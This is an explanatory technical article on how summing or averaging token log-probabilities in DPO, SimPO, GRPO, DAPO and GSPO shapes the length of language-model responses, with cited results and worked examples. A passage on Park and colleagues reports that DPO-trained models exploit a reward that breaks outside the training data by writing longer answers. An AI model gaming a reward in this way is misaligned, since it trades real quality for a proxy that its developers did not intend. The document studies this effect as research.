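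$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{q(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{q(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in reward into the probability that the judge prefers $y_w$.

Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes per token add up to a large change in a long answer. Suppose the judge preferred a 50-token answer to a 300-token one, and training has so far made both more probable.

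| Nats | Chosen (50 tokens) | Rejected (300 tokens) | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio per token | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total log-ratio | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The chosen answer gained three times as much per token as the long rejected answer, but its total gain is smaller, so the model still ranks the pair incorrectly by total. If the judge had chosen the long answer, the model would already rank the pair correctly.

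Summing makes the longer answer dominate the comparison whether the judge chose or rejected it, so it does not automatically favour long answers. But if judges choose the longer answer slightly more often, the model can learn to use length as an easy way to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

### Answers twice as long as the training data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In the dialogue set, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summary set, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference, gave longer answers.

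The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but on the model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. Park and colleagues conclude that the model exploits a reward that goes wrong outside its training data. However, some of this correlation would exist even if training never favoured length. The expected log-ratio of a model's own answers is its KL divergence from the reference, and every position adds an amount that is never negative on average, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards. This may be why a length penalty did not remove the correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 penalised settings.

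The penalty itself worked well. It subtracts $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which adds $\alpha(T_w - T_l)$ inside the $\sigma$ of the loss, so a pair with a longer chosen answer needs a smaller difference in log-ratio. In one comparison on dialogue, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data) and reached its best win rate there, as judged by GPT-4. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. The penalised model improved throughout and ended with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. A developer watching the KL curve of the ordinary run would have seen the model move steadily away from the reference, but could not have told from the curve that much of this movement went into longer answers.

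DPO still lengthens the answers of newer models. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that it made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at half a billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. Park and colleagues' penalty removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so the trained models tended to favour the shorter answer when the two in a pair differed in length.

### SimPO and average log-likelihood

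Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the total with an average and dropped the reference model. Their reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \ln p(y \mid x)$$

This is the average log-likelihood, and ranking answers by it favours fluent ones. The loss also includes a fixed margin, $\gamma$, by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Training doesn't need to run a reference model, so it took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation.

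A preference loss without a reference model needs to divide each response's log-likelihood by its length. Suppose every token has a surprisal of 0.5 nats. A 300-token chosen answer then has a total log-likelihood of −150, and a 50-token rejected one has −25. Training on totals has to close this 125-nat gap, which it does by inflating the probability of long text. If the short answer is the chosen one, its total is already higher, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. DPO avoids this problem because both log-ratios start at zero, whatever the lengths.

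The experiments fit this explanation, since the model wrote long, repetitive text when Meng and colleagues removed the division. They measured quality mainly by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

| Length-controlled win rate | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
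| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |

The table is weaker evidence against DPO's use of summed log-probabilities, because SimPO differs from DPO in three ways and most of its advantage with the base model disappeared when the margin was removed. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's win rate was 44.7% and DPO's was 40.3%, but the average lengths of their answers were within 1% of each other, so SimPO did not win by writing less.

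On held-out text, the correlation between answer length and average log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Using long answers to compute perplexity would therefore lower the score most for SimPO without the division, although its output was the worst.

### Strings that never end

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for dividing by length. Its argument starts from the fact that a model can assign some of its probability to endless strings. These strings also cause a problem in the derivation of DPO, because the normalizing term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and may be infinite if the reward grows with length.

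Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of stopping at every token, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward rises by 0.002 per token. Each extra token makes a response 1% less likely under the reference but multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by 1.02. The terms of $Z(x)$ therefore grow with length, and no best model exists, because another token always raises the reward by more than it raises the KL penalty. A limit on length restores a best model, but its responses run nearly to the limit.

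Malladi then considers preference data from language-model judges that tend to rate long answers higher. If such a judge's reward is length times quality per token, dividing the reward by length gives the quality per token. Setting that quality equal to the average log-likelihood gives SimPO's loss without the margin.

The right correction depends on how the judge's preference for length works. If the judge instead adds a fixed bonus for every token, whatever the quality, the right correction is to subtract that bonus, as Park and colleagues do. Malladi cites evidence that some reward models' scores grow linearly with length, but this doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict it. Malladi also acknowledges that the argument works backwards from length normalisation and covers only one situation.

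Later work is divided on length normalisation. A common compromise keeps DPO's reference model but divides each log-ratio by response length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this version as more stable and its answers as more concise. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses it with $\beta = 5$, because a reward gap computed from totals partly reflects length. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its own method significantly hurt results on two chat benchmarks, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that length normalisation did not help in choosing training pairs.

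Dividing by length also changes the effect of $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, each token's log-ratio has a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token answer, as in ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. In a 500-token answer the weight is 0.01, which ties the model much more loosely to the reference model. A fair comparison of summed and averaged log-ratios therefore requires tuning $\beta$ separately for each.

### GRPO divides by length

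GRPO starts from the opposite choice. For a group of $G$ responses to one problem, and leaving out clipping, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{T_i}\left(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,T_i}\right)$$

$A_i$ is the response's advantage, positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model generated the response. The formula averages over the tokens in each response, so every response counts equally apart from its advantage.

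At the first update on a batch, every $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1, and the formula gives the same update as ordinary policy-gradient training with $A_i/T_i$ in place of $A_i$. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Divided by length, this is −0.00115 per token for a 500-token response and −0.000115 for a 5,000-token one. A wrong response that is ten times longer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token, which creates an incentive for wrong responses to be long. For correct responses the incentive is to be short, because a shorter response gets more reward per token.

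The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO's loss may have caused part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides each response's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy on five benchmarks stayed about as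 high.

This is good evidence that the loss can lengthen responses without improving them. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That change could matter too, since hard problems tend to produce long, wrong responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the proposed mechanism. In a simpler training method with the same division by length, models that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports a much smaller effect early in a GRPO run. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens and correct ones stayed at 212, but the test covered only 100 problems.

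The extra length also distorts later measurements. If a model changes only in that it writes longer, rambling responses to problems it can't solve, its KL divergence per token can be lower, which makes it seem to have stayed closer to its reference model.

Liu and colleagues also found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO, although PPO's published formula has no such term. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every training sequence has the same number of tokens.

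### DAPO's pooled average

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sums the token losses over all responses in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Every token in the group then counts equally, apart from its advantage. The team argued that GRPO gave too little weight to the tokens of long responses, so the model learned too little from good long solutions and was penalized too little for gibberish and repetition in bad ones. Under GRPO, entropy and response length both rose in an unhealthy way. A developer who relied on entropy as a sign of exploration could easily have mistaken its rise for an improvement.

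The change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, a small part of DAPO's overall improvement from 30% to 50%. The team valued it more for training stability and healthier growth in response length. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on understanding short video dramas, still builds on DAPO's loss.

### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, also changes the ratio $\rho$. The reward belongs to the whole response, so they use one ratio for the whole response:

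$$s_i = \left(\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response. Their aim was stable training, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The exponent $1/T_i$ keeps the ratio manageable. If every token has become 1% more likely, a 1,000-token response has become about 21,000 times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for search agents that uses GSPO, explains that the normalisation reduces variance and puts responses of different lengths on a comparable scale.

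The drawback is that $s_i$ no longer corrects exactly for changes in the model since it generated the response, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. This may matter little, because *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from a close variant of GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped.

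GSPO clips the change in a response's probability using a per-token average, so longer responses can change more in total. With an upper limit of 1.0025 on that average, a correct 1,000-token response can become 12 times as likely before clipping stops its updates, and a 10,000-token response can become about 70 billion times as likely.

GSPO also keeps GRPO's length bias. Differentiating $s_i$ gives a factor of $1/T_i$, so every response again counts equally, whatever its length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO under the same conditions. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They attribute this to GSPO's clipping, which has a wider upper limit than lower one and discards more wrong responses than correct ones, leaving mostly the incentive to give short correct responses.

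They removed the bias by multiplying each response's loss by its length. On AIME 2024, accuracy was up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-parameter one. Responses also grew faster than with GSPO. Replacing averages with totals therefore produced shorter responses than GRPO but longer ones than GSPO. Response length also depended on the training data. Under GSPO, responses shrank on one dataset but grew when the team added harder mathematics problems.

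### Why no choice is neutral

In an example group of eight responses, two are correct and 500 tokens long, three are wrong and 500 tokens long, and three are wrong and 3,500 tokens long. The table shows each kind's share of the total weight in the update, ignoring signs and clipping.

| Loss | Correct | Short wrong | Long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response average (GRPO, GSPO) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
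| Total or pooled average (Dr. GRPO, DAPO) | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 50% | 6% | 44% |

Averaging the loss within each response gives correct and wrong responses equal weight, but a token in a long wrong response then has only a seventh of the weight of a token in a short one. Summing the loss, or averaging it over all tokens in the batch, gives every token in a wrong response the same weight, but three rambling responses then account for most of the update.

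Liu and colleagues make a strong case for summing over tokens. If accuracy is the only goal, summing, unlike dividing by each response's length, gives the correct direction of improvement on average over many groups. But a real update uses a limited number of responses, and the long ones can dominate it.

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only how the loss averaged over tokens. Training with the pooled average gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, but the per-response average gave higher final accuracy in three of the four. They argue that pooling suits models whose response lengths vary widely, while per-response averaging suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than correct ones.

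Their own method, in the bottom row of the table, averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. It had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, though its lead was only about 0.3 percentage points in two of them. It isn't neutral to length either, because if all the wrong responses to a problem double in length, the penalty per token halves, as it does in GRPO.

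The direction of the bias also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists had positive advantages more often than longer ones, so GRPO's division by length pushed the model to report fewer objects. The developers switched to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to get longer outputs, but Liu and colleagues had introduced it to stop outputs from growing.
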